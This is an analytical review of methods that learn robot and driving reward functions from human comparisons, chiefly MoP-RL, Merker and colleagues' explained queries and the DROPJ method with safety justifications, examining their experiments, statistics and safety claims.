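Liu and colleagues compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE, a 2021 method that also learns from comparisons but is model-free, meaning it trains its policy by acting in the environment without a simulator. Both methods got the same number of comparisons. The tasks were a maze in which the agent knows its coordinates, the same maze seen as an image, and a robot arm that scratches an itch on a person's arm. All three tasks are themselves computer simulations. The table gives PEBBLE's results with the largest number of runs it had on each task.

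| Task and comparisons | Method | Exploration runs | Training runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with coordinates, 60 | PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 100% success |
| | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 100% |
| | MoP-RL, 2 demonstrations | 1,000 | 18 | 100% |
| Maze as an image, 1,000 | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 0% |
| | MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 25% |
| | MoP-RL, 10 demonstrations | 2,000 | 800 | 69% |
| Itch scratching, 80 | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | reward −46.1 |
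| | MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | reward −26.9 |

The success rates come from 16 test runs each, and the rewards from only four. MoP-RL also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip after 5,000 exploration runs, but this experiment did not include a comparison to PEBBLE.

Liu and colleagues conclude that MoP-RL needs far fewer interactions with the environment. This holds for the training runs on all three tasks, and for the total on the image maze, where MoP-RL was clearly better. On the other two tasks, MoP-RL used more runs in total than PEBBLE. In the maze with coordinates, MoP-RL took 1,030 runs to reach 100%, and PEBBLE took 350. For itch scratching, the totals were 2,508 and 250, though MoP-RL earned a better reward.

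Like Reddy and colleagues, they answer that the simulator can be reused, here for many users. In the maze with coordinates, MoP-RL would need fewer runs than PEBBLE from the fourth user on, or from the sixth if PEBBLE can also reuse its exploration runs.

The exploration runs are also the most dangerous part. In the maze with coordinates, the agent acted at random. In the other tasks, it was trained with a reward only for reaching states it had rarely visited. A car trained this way would have reason to drive onto the grass, into a ditch or into the oncoming lane. In the itch-scratching task, the user wants the robot to keep its force below a limit, but the robot made 2,500 exploration runs before it had learned anything about that limit.

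None of the tests counted unsafe states, so the claim that the method is safer rests on the imagined questions and the smaller number of training runs. The user was a program that made no mistakes and skipped pairs with nearly equal rewards. Liu and colleagues list studies with real users and safety-critical tasks as future work.

### Telling the user what the robot is unsure about

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) later tested comparisons with real people, for a robot that already has some demonstrations. They observe that people can't attend to everything while they teach. Someone guiding a robot arm that holds a mug of coffee may keep the mug away from a laptop but forget about its distance from a person. The robot then draws false conclusions about that distance, and if it chooses questions by ordinary information gain, it uses its first questions to correct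 them.

Before asking any questions, Merker and colleagues' program divides the features into three groups. It uses their earlier method to detect, from statistical patterns in the demonstrations, which features the user taught well and which poorly, and a language model to identify those irrelevant to the task. The program keeps its estimates for the well-taught features, discards those for the poorly taught ones, and sets the weights of the irrelevant ones close to zero. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is then about the poorly taught features, so the pairs of clips with the highest information gain are those that differ in these features. The program can also explain its questions by telling the user that the robot is uncertain about, say, the distance to the laptop and asking them to focus on it.

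In simulation, correcting the beliefs in this way raised the achieved reward by an average of 13.0% after five comparisons and 11.3% after ten, across 20 set-ups. The largest gain in any one set-up was 30.8%, after four comparisons.

Twelve people then tried all four combinations of corrected or uncorrected beliefs, with or without explanations. Each combination involved two tasks of ten comparisons. Correcting the beliefs and adding explanations both significantly improved the learned reward. Each helped by about the same amount alone, and the two together helped most. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But participants didn't significantly prefer the versions with explanations, and some disliked having to focus on one feature when they wanted to balance several.

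The simulations suggest that this complaint is justified. When one feature was poorly taught, explanations helped at first, but performance declined with more comparisons. If people judge only the distance to the laptop, their answers don't show how much that distance matters compared with keeping the mug upright. Safety often depends on these trade-offs. Merker and colleagues propose widening the focus as the robot learns, but they have not tested this.

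The user study was also easier than real use. The program received the correct division of features, so mistakes in the diagnosis couldn't affect the result. And the researchers told participants the four goals in advance, such as staying away from the laptop, so the study measured how well people can pass on a given rule through their answers, as with the contractors' sketches in the 3D test.

Merker and colleagues also ran the learned behaviour on a real robot arm that carried a knife through a kitchen and was meant to keep it away from a stove and a cat. A simulated user had answered the comparisons. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the knife still passed much closer to it after ten ordinary comparisons than after ten comparisons with corrected beliefs.

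They showed all the comparisons in simulation because arbitrary movements on a real arm would be unsafe. A safety filter could block the dangerous movements, but users would then see only acceptable behaviour. Merker and colleagues cite researchers who argue that reward models fitted to such data score the behaviour people reject too highly.

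## DROPJ: a person drives in the learned simulator

ReQueST needs a lot of computation to search for its questions, even when the user compares clips instead of labelling them. Kazantzidis and colleagues dropped the search in their 2026 method, DROPJ. A person drives in the learned simulator for about five minutes, sometimes leaving the road on purpose, and the program cuts all its clips from those drives. DROPJ is the closest successor to ReQueST, and the researchers compared the two on Car Racing with real people answering the queries.

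DROPJ stands for Dream-World Reward Learning from One-Shot Human Preferences and Justifications. The dream world is the learned simulator, and "one-shot" means the user does all the driving in one go, before answering any questions. A justification is a reason the user gives for a preference, for example that the rejected clip was unsafe.

### The four steps

1. Train the simulator. Kazantzidis and colleagues played 600 games from the keyboard and trained a simulator of the same design as Reddy and colleagues' on the recordings. This took about ten hours on one graphics processor.
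2. Drive in the simulator. The simulator draws a frame, the user presses an arrow key, and the simulator predicts and draws the next frame. The user made ten drives of about 30 seconds each, exploring widely and visiting unsafe states deliberately.
3. Ask about the drives. The program picks pairs of 20-step clips at random from the ten drives, and the user says which clip is better. In the full method, the user first says whether each clip is safe. An ensemble of three networks then learns the reward from the answers through the Bradley-Terry formula.
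4. Deploy a planner. Every four steps, model-predictive control runs 15 candidate action sequences through the simulator and picks the one with the highest predicted return.

The candidate sequences come from a short list of driving straight, turning, braking and combinations of two such moves. *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, a shorter conference paper by Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues on the same experiments, shows one round of planning. Each sequence lasts 15 steps, about half a second of driving. Going straight has a predicted return of 0.63, and a constant hard right turn has −1.54. The best sequence, at 0.80, steers hard right for one step and then goes straight, so the car carries out its first four actions and plans again. None of the 15 sequences in this example uses more than a fifth of full gas, so some of the car's good behaviour may come from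 the list rather than from what the user taught it.

### The user does the searching

DROPJ picks its clips at random from drives in which a person acted with a purpose, for example by cutting a corner or heading into the grass. The purpose matters because Reddy and colleagues had found that random driving in a simulator produced poor questions. Kazantzidis and colleagues tried other ways of choosing clips in early tests and found no significant advantage. The choice is also limited, since ten drives of 1,000 steps contain only 500 clips of 20 steps that don't overlap.

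The drawback is that the user makes all the clips before the reward model is trained. DROPJ therefore has no equivalent of ReQueST's high-reward search, and the user cannot drive to the reward model's weak points. Christiano and colleagues had the same problem when they asked all their questions early. It should be milder here, because a person can show good and bad driving from the beginning, whereas their first clips came from an agent acting at random. But the user still has to think of the faults in advance. Most people would think of driving onto the grass, but few would think of a less obvious fault, such as turning on the spot, that the reward model might happen to score highly.

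Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest starting with the user's drives and then running one or more rounds of ReQueST's search to cover what the drives miss. This seems sensible and would involve far less waiting than running ReQueST from the start, but they did not test it.

They also expect the method to scale well, because the time it takes to drive does not depend on how many controls the agent has. For robot arms, they propose tracking the user's hand, and for large vehicles, using the remote-driving rigs that companies already have for testing. However, the user must be able to operate the machine, whereas a ReQueST user only has to judge its behavior. The conference paper acknowledges this limitation and gives the example of flying a helicopter, which someone who can judge a flight can't necessarily do and for which few developers have enough qualified people.

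### Separating the changes

DROPJ differs from ReQueST in where the clips come from, what the user is asked about them, and whether the user is asked about safety separately. Kazantzidis and colleagues built variants to test each change on its own.

| Method | Source of the clips | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | Gradient search, repeated after each round of answers | Labels each step good, unsafe or neutral |
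| DROS | Ten drives by a person | Labels each step good, unsafe or neutral |
| DROP | Ten drives by a person | Picks the better clip |
| DROPe | Ten drives by a person | Picks the better clip or calls them equal |
| DROPJ | Ten drives by a person | Says whether each clip is safe, then compares them if both are |

In DROP, the user has to skip a pair if neither clip is better. DROPe records a tie, which the program treats as a target of 50% in the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose the reward model predicts returns of 3 and 2 for two clips, and so a 73% chance that the user picks the first. If the user calls them equal, the penalty is

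$$-0.5\ln 0.73 - 0.5\ln 0.27 \approx 0.81$$

The penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when the two predicted returns are equal, so training moves them closer together. Ties made no clear difference in the end, as the best DROP and DROPe models did not differ significantly in return (p = 0.18) or grass rate (p = 0.49), the share of an episode's steps that the car spends on grass or kerb.

### ReQueST against DROS

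Comparing ReQueST with DROS shows what the user's driving adds, because both use the same labels, the same type of reward model and the same planner. DROS had the higher average return at every number of labels tested. Neither method was consistently better at staying off the grass.

Kazantzidis and colleagues attribute the higher return to more varied clips. They measured variety with a determinantal point process, which works on short windows of consecutive frames. The program turns each frame into a vector of length 1 and computes the determinant of the table of similarities between the vectors in the window. For a window of two frames with similarity $c$, this is

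$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & c\\ c & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1 - c^2$$

Two identical frames score 0, two with a similarity of 0.9 score 0.19, and two with no similarity score 1. A clip's diversity is the sum of the scores over all the windows. The average diversity was 25.64 for DROS's clips and 14.38 for ReQueST's.

This measures how much the picture changes within a clip. A car that drives briskly through a bend scores high and a stationary car scores near 0, but ten copies of the same bend would score as well as ten different bends. The researchers also compared clips with one another using t-SNE, which places similar states close together on a flat map. DROS's states were spread over the whole map, while ReQueST's formed tight clusters.

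The set-up may explain some of this clustering. ReQueST's search started from 15 recorded frames (Kazantzidis, 2025, *Data for 'Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications'*), and the code release, *DROPJ*, lists the same 15 frames as a required input. A ReQueST clip lasts about 1.5 seconds, so the car could not get far from one of those 15 starting points, while each of the user's drives lasted 30 seconds. With more starting frames, ReQueST's clips would probably have covered more of the map.

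ReQueST also covered a few regions that DROS missed. Kazantzidis and colleagues think these are rare situations that the agent does not need to prioritise. That may be right for maximising return, but it is a poor assumption for safety, because the car can crash in a rare situation.

The evidence that DROS earns a higher return is also weaker than the researchers first claimed. The conference paper reports significant differences in return between ReQueST and all the other methods. In the longer paper, a Mann-Whitney test, which compares the rankings of two sets of results, gives p = 0.0605 for ReQueST against DROS. With ten test drives per method, this means that DROS scored higher in about 71 of the 100 possible pairings. The test is one-sided, so it assumes in advance that ReQueST could only be worse, and a two-sided test would give about 0.12. For the grass rate, the p-value is 1. DROS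 may well be better at collecting reward, but the time it saves is a stronger reason to prefer it.

### Four hours of waiting

ReQueST took 3 minutes and 13.58 seconds to generate one 50-step clip. Kazantzidis and colleagues' best ReQueST model needed 75 clips, each with 49 labels, so the user had to wait

$$75 \times 193.58\ \text{s} = 14{,}518.5\ \text{s} \approx 242\ \text{minutes}$$

in addition to the time spent answering. With the other methods, the user spent five minutes driving instead. The table gives the time needed to reach the best model of each method.

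| Method | Seconds per query | Queries | Answering (min) | Making the clips (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | 1.66 | 3,675 | 102 | 242 (waiting) |
| DROS | 1.66 | 2,205 | 61 | 5 (driving) |
| DROP | 7.09 | 500 | 59 | 5 (driving) |
| DROPe | 7.36 | 500 | 62 | 5 (driving) |
| DROPJ | 7.88 | 500 | 66 | 5 (driving) |

ReQueST therefore took nearly six hours, and the other methods took a little over one. These totals exclude recording the 600 games for the simulator. All five methods need those games, which take another five hours of driving at 30 seconds each.

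The 242 minutes depend on which ReQueST model counts as the best. In the conference paper, the best model is one trained on 45 clips, which needed 145 minutes of waiting and only 2,205 labels. The best DROS model needed the same number of labels, so with this ReQueST model the difference in answering time between ReQueST and DROS would disappear, but the difference in waiting time would still be large.

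The wait is a real drawback of ReQueST, but the user doesn't have to sit through all of it, and a developer with more computers could shorten it considerably. In Reddy and colleagues' version, each round produces one clip for each of four acquisition functions. The searches for these clips don't depend on one another, so four machines could run them at the same time while the user does something else. Faster hardware would help too, though Kazantzidis and colleagues reply that more complex tasks would need more gradient steps.

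### Comparisons against labels

A comparison takes more than four times as long as a label, so Kazantzidis and colleagues compared the methods by feedback time rather than by number of queries. After about 20 minutes of feedback, DROP, DROPe and DROPJ all had considerably higher returns than DROS.

In 20 minutes, a user can label about 720 steps (15 clips) or compare about 170 pairs (340 clips). Since neighbouring steps usually get the same label, the comparisons cover many more situations.

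The quality of the labels may also matter. The user had to guess which frames showed new road, whereas it is easy to see which of two cars got further. This would explain why labels did worse despite having an advantage in the test. The advantage is that the program converts labels into rewards of 10, −1 and 0, the same numbers the researchers used to score the finished agent. The methods that learn from comparisons did not receive those numbers.

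However, the methods differed in other ways too. The clips for comparison were 20 steps long and those for labelling 50, the planner looked 15 steps ahead instead of 25, and the reward models had different designs. Kazantzidis and colleagues chose the planning horizon that worked best for each method, which is fair, but it means we can't credit the whole improvement to the type of question. They also report no significance test between DROS and DROP or DROPe, only one between DROS and DROPJ (p = 0.0002 for the return), which adds the safety questions. The advantage of comparisons looks large enough to be real, but its exact size is uncertain.

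### Who the users were

Kazantzidis and colleagues describe their tests as real-user experiments. According to the notes that accompany the data, it came from these researchers, who collected it between May and September 2024. One person gave the original answers for all the methods. A second person later answered all of DROPJ's queries and some of DROP's and DROPe's, at similar speeds of 6.4 to 8.1 seconds per query. Nobody repeated the labelling for ReQueST and DROS.

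This still improves on Reddy and colleagues' simulated user, because a person looked at the imagined clips and answered. It also gives a rough idea of how often people can't answer. Of the 600 pairs for DROPJ, both labellers skipped 172, or 29%. Some clips contained simulator artefacts. Other pairs were clear but awkward to judge, such as one in which one car leaves the road and the other returns to it.

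But the authors knew what the experiment was supposed to show and how the reward model would use their answers. They almost certainly knew which method they were helping, since each one uses its own kind of question. This matters most for the five minutes of driving, where the user has the most freedom. Someone who understands the method will know to include slow and fast driving, sharp bends and several ways of leaving the road, while a customer who doesn't might just drive around the track.

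The user's answers also followed a protocol written in advance, as the contractors' sketches did in the 3D test. The user preferred a clip in which the car stayed on the road to one in which it touched the grass. Otherwise, the user preferred the clip in which the car covered more distance or took a harder bend.

### Ten drives with one trained model

The researchers evaluated every model over ten trials, each on a new random track. The spread of the results therefore measures how much one trained model's driving varies between tracks, but not how much the outcome would change if another person drove in the simulator or if the program retrained the reward model from a different starting point. A p-value from these trials applies to the two particular models compared, rather than to the two methods in general.

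Choosing the best model adds to the problem. For each method, Kazantzidis and colleagues trained models on different numbers of queries, looked at their returns and grass rates in the game, and used the best one for the statistical tests. The best-scoring model has usually been a little lucky, so its results overstate what the next attempt would achieve. Every method benefited, which limits the bias between them, but a method whose results vary more from model to model benefits more. It would have been cleaner to choose the models on one set of tracks and compare them on another.

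### The baseline that knew the true reward

Kazantzidis and colleagues also trained DrQ-v2 in the real game with the true reward function. DrQ-v2 is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for tasks in which the agent's only input is images. It shifts the training images slightly at random so that the network doesn't learn to depend on exact positions in the image. During training, the car spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass. The researchers use DrQ-v2's average return of about 2,800 as an upper bound for the other methods.

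In the conference paper, the best agent that learned from comparisons, a version equivalent to DROPe, had an average return of 2,423, or 87% of DrQ-v2's. The gap was statistically significant (p = 0.038), though the longer paper notes that DROPe nearly matched DrQ-v2 in some episodes. This is a strong result for an agent that never practised in the real game and whose reward model learned from about an hour of one person's answers.

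An agent trained to copy the driver would have been a useful second baseline. Kazantzidis and colleagues say they don't use the drives in the simulator for imitation because imitation generalises poorly to unseen cases. But the 600 recorded games contain five hours of mostly safe driving together with the driver's actions, which is the data behaviour cloning needs. Training the copy would have required no simulator and no questions. It might have failed in the way Ross and colleagues predict, or it might have driven quite well, but the experiments didn't test it.

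Some evidence suggests that the learned reward carries over to new conditions. The car drove the track clockwise, against the usual direction. It still did well when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but much worse when they changed both. The researchers think the reward model had learned to reward grey and penalise green, so neither cue was available once both colours changed.

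### Counting the steps on grass

Kazantzidis and colleagues report zero unsafe states in training, but they exclude the 600 games used to train the simulator, in which they sometimes drove unsafely on purpose.

They don't say how often the car was on the grass. At 1,000 steps per game, the recordings contain 600,000 steps. "Mostly safe" driving could mean that the car was on the grass for one step in twelve, which makes 50,000 steps, the same as DrQ-v2, or for one in a hundred, which makes 6,000.

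They got a firmer limit from another experiment, in which they trained simulators on fewer recordings and repeated the later steps. With only 25 games, the simulator could barely draw a bend, but the car still drove surprisingly well, though its return and grass rate got worse, mainly with plain comparisons. Those 25 games contain 25,000 steps. Even if the car had spent all of them on the grass, the total would have been half of DrQ-v2's. With ten games, the car could hardly drive. So the approach can probably avoid a lot of unsafe driving even for somebody who starts without any recordings, if they accept a somewhat worse driver. It is unclear whether the 600-game version avoided any.

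Testing adds more, because choosing the best model or planning horizon by its results in the real game means letting the bad ones drive too. The conference paper reports the grass rates of 16 models that differ only in how much weight they give to safety and to other reasons. If each figure is an average over ten drives of 1,000 steps, these tests alone put the car on the grass for about 48,000 steps. The researchers ran them to understand the method, and a developer who already knew good settings could skip them. But a developer with a real car would first have to find those settings, and doing so without real driving would require a good enough learned simulator. DrQ-v2's 50,000 steps don't include its own testing either.

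Safe training is much less useful if the finished car then leaves the road several times an hour. The version equivalent to DROPe spent 6.3% of its steps on the grass, or 63 steps per drive. At that rate, it would reach DrQ-v2's 50,000 steps on the grass after about 800 drives, which take less than seven hours. Changing the source of the clips did not solve this problem, and neither did replacing labels with plain comparisons, which don't record why the user rejected a clip. After 40 minutes of feedback, only DROPJ had a clearly lower grass rate than the rest.

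## DROPJ: telling the agent that safety was the reason

DROPJ adds the reason that plain comparisons leave out. For each pair of clips, Kazantzidis and colleagues put up to three questions to the user:

1. Is the first clip safe?
2. Is the second clip safe?
3. If both are safe, which one is better, or are they equally good?

When only one clip is safe, the program records that clip as preferred and skips the third question. When neither is safe, it records a tie.

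The researchers had already let users give safety as a reason in a much simpler setting. In *How to Train Your Agent* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2022), an agent moved around a small grid and died if it stepped into water. The agent proposed two moves, and the user chose one and gave a warning if either was deadly. In 1,000 simulated trials, an earlier method without warnings averaged 0.07 deaths per training run. Adding warnings cut this to 0.04, and asking further questions about other possible moves cut it to 0.02. An agent trained with Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, died at least 20 times. Eight people also trained a small mobile robot on the same grid, in about five minutes on average. But the agent learned while it acted, so it could still die on a move it made without asking. DROPJ instead has users give safety reasons about clips from the learned simulator.

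### From reasons to numbers

The program turns each answer into a target $\mu$, the probability that the reward model should give to the user preferring the first clip. The default targets are:

| First clip | Second clip | User's choice | Target $\mu$ | Fitted difference in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | (no third question) | 1 | no upper limit |
| Safe | Safe | First | 0.75 | 1.1 |
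| Safe | Safe | Equal | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | (no third question) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Safe | Safe | Second | 0.25 | −1.1 |
| Unsafe | Safe | (no third question) | 0 | no lower limit |

The last column follows from the way the program fits the reward model. Write $\Delta$ for the predicted return of the first clip minus that of the second. The Bradley-Terry formula converts $\Delta$ into a predicted probability $p$, and the penalty for the pair is $-\mu\ln p-(1-\mu)\ln(1-p)$. This is lowest when $p=\mu$, which means

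$$\Delta = \ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

A target of 0.75 gives a difference of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, and a target of 0.98 gives $\ln 49$, or about 3.9. With a target of 1, a larger difference always lowers the penalty further. But the penalty is already only 0.007 at a difference of 5, so in practice training stops at some finite value.

Plain comparisons use labels of 1 and 0 for every choice, including a choice between road and grass. DROPJ keeps those labels for safety answers and uses weaker ones for ordinary answers, so going further or taking a harder bend adds only about 1.1 to a clip's learned reward, while leaving the road can lower it by several times as much.

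These values are for a single pair, but the network has to fit hundreds of pairs at once. Suppose the user prefers clip A to B, B to C, and A to C, all for ordinary reasons. All three targets are 0.75, so each difference should be 1.1. But if A is 1.1 above B and B is 1.1 above C, then A is 2.2 above C. The best compromise puts A about 1.5 above C. Ordinary advantages can therefore grow somewhat beyond 1.1, but direct comparisons between the best and worst clips limit how far.

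### What Theorem 1 shows

Kazantzidis and colleagues support the scheme with a theorem stating that reward models learned with safety justifications prioritise safe behaviour over other performance objectives. The proof compares how strongly different answers affect the reward model during training, measured by $|p-\mu|$. If the model is undecided, with $p=0.5$, a safety answer with a target of $\mu=1$ has a strength of 0.5, twice the 0.25 of an ordinary answer with a target of $\mu=0.75$.

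This is correct, but it doesn't prove the theorem. The factor of two holds only while the model is undecided about both pairs, a condition that appears in the longer paper's proof but not in the theorem. The total effect of each kind of answer also depends on how many there are. About three quarters of the usable Car Racing pairs contained an unsafe clip, which helps the safety answers. In a task where danger is rare, many ordinary answers could outweigh a few safety answers, even if each ordinary answer had half the effect.

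More importantly, the proof covers only the reward model. Whether the car stays on the road also depends on the learned simulator and the planner, and the planner still adds up predicted rewards, so safety remains a soft constraint. The theorem is best read as an explanation of why the method tends to make the car safer, not as a guarantee of safety.

### Two unsafe clips count as equal

Suppose the car brushes the kerb for a single step in one clip and spends all of another deep in the grass. Neither clip is safe, so the program sets the target at 0.5 and training pulls their predicted returns together. The user cannot say that the second clip is much worse.

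This matters when every available plan is unsafe and the car has to choose the least bad one. It may also make the reward model penalize grass less in general. The model adds up rewards over steps, so the easiest way to give one step on the grass and twenty steps on the grass the same return is to make the penalty for each step very small. Comparisons between a safe and an unsafe clip counteract this, apparently enough on Car Racing. The proof of Theorem 1 also counts these ties among the safety answers and then relies on the claim that safety answers have targets further from 0.5, which is false for the ties.

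The labellers also skipped some pairs that would have taught the car how to recover. If one car was returning to the road and the other was staying on the grass, they gave no answer, because they didn't want to express a preference for an unsafe clip. The reward model can still learn that returning is better, since that clip ends with steps on the road, but the labellers never state this preference directly. A user who cares what the car does after a mistake would probably want to state it.

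### A safer and slower car

After 500 comparisons, DROPJ's car did not touch the grass in ten test drives, while DROPe's spent 6.3% of its steps there. In their conference paper, Kazantzidis and colleagues report an average return of 2,097 for DROPJ, 13% below DROPe's. Under the scoring rule, DROPJ's car therefore reached roughly 210 patches of road per drive and DROPe's about 249.

The DROPJ car slowed down carefully for bends, while cars trained without justifications often did not slow down and sometimes ran onto the grass or spun out. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest using comparisons without justifications for a car race and DROPJ for driving in a city centre.

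DROPJ's improvement in safety, measured by grass rate, is statistically significant against both DROP (p = 0.0036) and DROPe (p = 0.0215). These p-values come from Dunn's test, which compares pairs of methods after an overall test has found a difference, and are corrected for multiple comparisons. DROPJ's loss of return is significant against DROPe (p = 0.0058) but not against DROP (p = 0.16).

The car stayed on the road in all ten drives, but that is a small sample. Each drive lasts about half a minute, for a total of about five minutes. A car that leaves the road in one drive out of ten on average would still have a 35% chance of completing ten clean drives. The result shows that DROPJ is safer than plain comparisons on this game, but not how rare its failures are.

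### Which weights work

The developer chooses the numbers 1 and 0.75, which Kazantzidis and colleagues call the weights of the safety reason and the ordinary, or default, reason. They tried 16 combinations of weights on the same number of comparisons. Each cell shows the average return, followed by the grass rate.

| Ordinary weight | Safety 0.6 | Safety 0.75 | Safety 0.9 | Safety 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
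| 0.6 | 446 (47.5%) | 1,082 (21.4%) | 1,272 (13.1%) | 1,986 (0.2%) |
| 0.75 | −235 (50.9%) | 1,014 (19.2%) | 1,332 (11.7%) | 2,097 (0.0%) |
| 0.9 | −365 (56.7%) | −173 (53.6%) | 1,095 (21.7%) | 2,034 (1.1%) |
| 1 | −658 (76.5%) | −689 (78.8%) | 547 (19.2%) | 2,423 (6.3%) |

The bottom right cell is equivalent to DROPe. Each row up from there lowers only the weight given to ordinary answers, and the grass rate falls from 6.3% to 1.1% and then to zero. This is the paper's clearest evidence that the reasons themselves make the difference. Lowering the weight too far, to 0.6, makes the car slightly worse in both respects.

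The table also shows the limits of Theorem 1, which requires the safety weight to be larger than the ordinary weight and both to be above 0.5. Six of the 16 combinations meet these conditions. In three of those six, where the safety weight is 0.75 or 0.9, the car spent between 11.7% and 21.4% of its steps on the grass, more than with plain comparisons. A safety weight larger than the ordinary weight is therefore not enough to make the car safer than it would be without justifications. The good results all have a safety weight of exactly 1.

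The formula for the fitted difference suggests why. With a safety weight of 0.9, the target difference is $\ln 9$, or 2.2, however long the unsafe car stays on the grass. Suppose a perfectly safe clip is compared with two unsafe ones, one in which the car spends a single step on the grass and one in which it spends all 20 steps there. If every step on the grass carries the same penalty, the difference can't be 2.2 in both comparisons. The best compromise is a penalty of about 0.12 per step. The penalty for a brief slip onto the grass is then much smaller than the 1.1 that an ordinary advantage can bring, so the planner will accept the slip. With a weight of 1, the comparisons don't conflict, because both push the penalty upwards. The researchers don't offer this explanation, and it leaves out much of what the network learns, but it fits the sharp improvement in the last column.

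### Wrong answers

The targets determine how much damage a person's mistaken answer does. Kazantzidis and colleagues tested this on the best models of DROP, DROPe and DROPJ by corrupting 60% of the answers about pairs in which both cars stayed on the road. DROP and DROPe got considerably worse, while DROPJ lost some return but stayed almost entirely off the grass. Reversing such an answer moves DROPJ's target only from 0.75 to 0.25, compared with 1 to 0 for the other two methods.

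All three methods failed, however, when the researchers corrupted answers about pairs with at least one unsafe clip. DROPJ's grass rate was somewhat robust to errors in up to 10% of these answers, but not to errors in more than 15%.

This is unsurprising given the fitting formula, because DROPJ's safety depends on nearly unanimous answers. If the user wrongly reverses 10% of the answers about similar pairs, the average target falls from 1 to 0.9, and the difference, previously unlimited, shrinks to 2.2. On average, this has the same effect as setting the safety weight to 0.9, which put the car on the grass for 11.7% of its steps in the sweep. At 25% errors, a safety answer would count no more than an ordinary one.

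Real mistakes appear to be rarer than this. Among the DROPJ pairs that both labellers answered, they disagreed on 6 of the 293 with an unsafe clip (2%) and 22 of the 97 with two safe clips (23%). Most disagreements concerned simulator artefacts or debatable driving, such as a car that drifts towards the grass and quickly corrects itself. The model trained on the second labeller's answers averaged a return of 2,086 and again never touched the grass.

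The 2% figure depends heavily on labellers being allowed to skip pairs. On another 32 pairs with an unsafe clip, one labeller answered and the other did not, so their answers failed to match on 38 of 325 pairs, or 12%. Someone who felt obliged to answer every time would probably make more mistakes. Both labellers also understood the protocol well and in the same way, whereas ordinary users may have different ideas about what counts as unsafe.

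The second labeller treated most borderline cases at the edge of the road as safe, while the first had called them unsafe or skipped them. Such differences don't cancel out as random errors might, and the second car drove close to the edge slightly more often. This did no harm on this track, but it shows that a labeller's habits can change what the agent treats as safe even when labellers rarely disagree.

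Kazantzidis and colleagues also propose a check for mistakes. The program trains an ensemble of reward models on an initial set of correct answers and compares each new answer with the ensemble's prediction. If the two differ too much, or the models' predictions differ from one another, it asks the user to recheck the answer. In a preliminary test, the researchers deliberately corrupted some answers after the experiment, and the check easily found obvious mistakes. But it needs an initial set of answers known to be correct, and it would also flag a correct answer about a danger missing from that set.

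### Poor simulators and changed roads

The researchers stopped recording at 600 games because further recordings barely reduced the simulator's error. With only 25 games, DROPJ lost very little return and stayed almost as safe. Kazantzidis and colleagues think the reward model had learned the aim of keeping to the road well enough to guide the car through bends despite the poor simulator. Safety justifications can therefore compensate for some flaws in a simulator, but with 10 games neither DROPJ nor DROPe could plan properly.

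They also tested the cars in other changed conditions without retraining:

- On a wider road, both cars drove about as well as before.
- On a narrower road, DROPe's car could not stay on the road unless the researchers retuned the planner. DROPJ's car kept to the road even where it barely fit.
- At very sharp bends, DROPJ's car mostly stayed on the road too, sometimes by stopping.
- With a larger car, which also handles differently, performance dropped slightly and DROPJ remained better at staying on the road.

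The researchers describe these tests only in words, so the size of DROPJ's advantage is unclear. Stopping at a bend is sensible in an empty game, but on a public road with traffic behind, it could be the more dangerous choice, and the safety question about grass would not reveal this. For small changes, the researchers suggest adding a few new recordings and comparisons. They also suggest varying colours and lighting in the original recordings, which would probably have helped when both the road and the grass changed colour.

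### Several hazards at once

Grass is the only danger in Car Racing. To study more dangers, Kazantzidis and colleagues built Obstacle Car Racing, which adds potholes and other cars to the track. Hitting a pothole with a wheel slows the car abruptly. The other cars follow a simple program that keeps them on the road at a fairly low speed. The researchers measured how many potholes the agent's car hit as a share of those it passed, and calculated the same share for its collisions with other cars.

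The new game needed a larger simulator and more human effort. With potholes alone, the user answered 1,000 comparisons at 8.66 seconds each, which took about 2.4 hours. With other cars added, the user answered 1,500 at 9.07 seconds each, which took about 3.8 hours, compared with about an hour for Car Racing. Part of the increase came from simulator artefacts, which made the user skip more pairs.

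The three questions become two. The user names the most serious problem that appears in either clip and then picks the better clip. The order of seriousness is a collision with a car, then a pothole, then grass, then any ordinary reason. Each has its own weight, and the program uses only the weight of the problem that the user names:

$$\mu = \begin{cases} w_k & \text{if the user prefers the first clip}\\ 0.5 & \text{if they are equal}\\ 1-w_k & \text{if the user prefers the second clip}\end{cases}$$

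Here $k$ is the most serious problem in the pair. Suppose the car hits a pothole and another car in the first clip and has no safety problems in the second. The user answers "car" and picks the second clip, so the target is $1-w_{\text{car}}$, and the pothole doesn't affect it. Unlike the original three questions, this format also lets the user prefer a clip on the grass to one with a collision, although both are unsafe.

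With potholes but no other cars, the results resembled those from Car Racing. Lowering the ordinary weight from 1 to 0.75, with both safety weights at 1, kept the car off the grass and out of potholes more often. This time the return rose too, because a car that gets stuck in potholes has less time to cover the track. With the pothole weight lowered to 0.95, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes. With the grass weight lowered to 0.95 instead, it nearly always avoided potholes, sometimes by driving on the grass.

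When the track also had other cars, lowering the ordinary weight no longer gave a clear improvement. The table compares the main settings with all four weights at 1.

| Ordinary | Grass | Potholes | Cars | Change in driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Fewer collisions with cars, more grass and potholes |
| 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 | Very few potholes and no collisions with cars, more grass |
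| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | Almost no grass, more potholes and collisions with cars |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | Very little grass, more collisions with cars, slightly more potholes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | Slightly less grass, more potholes, slightly more collisions with cars |

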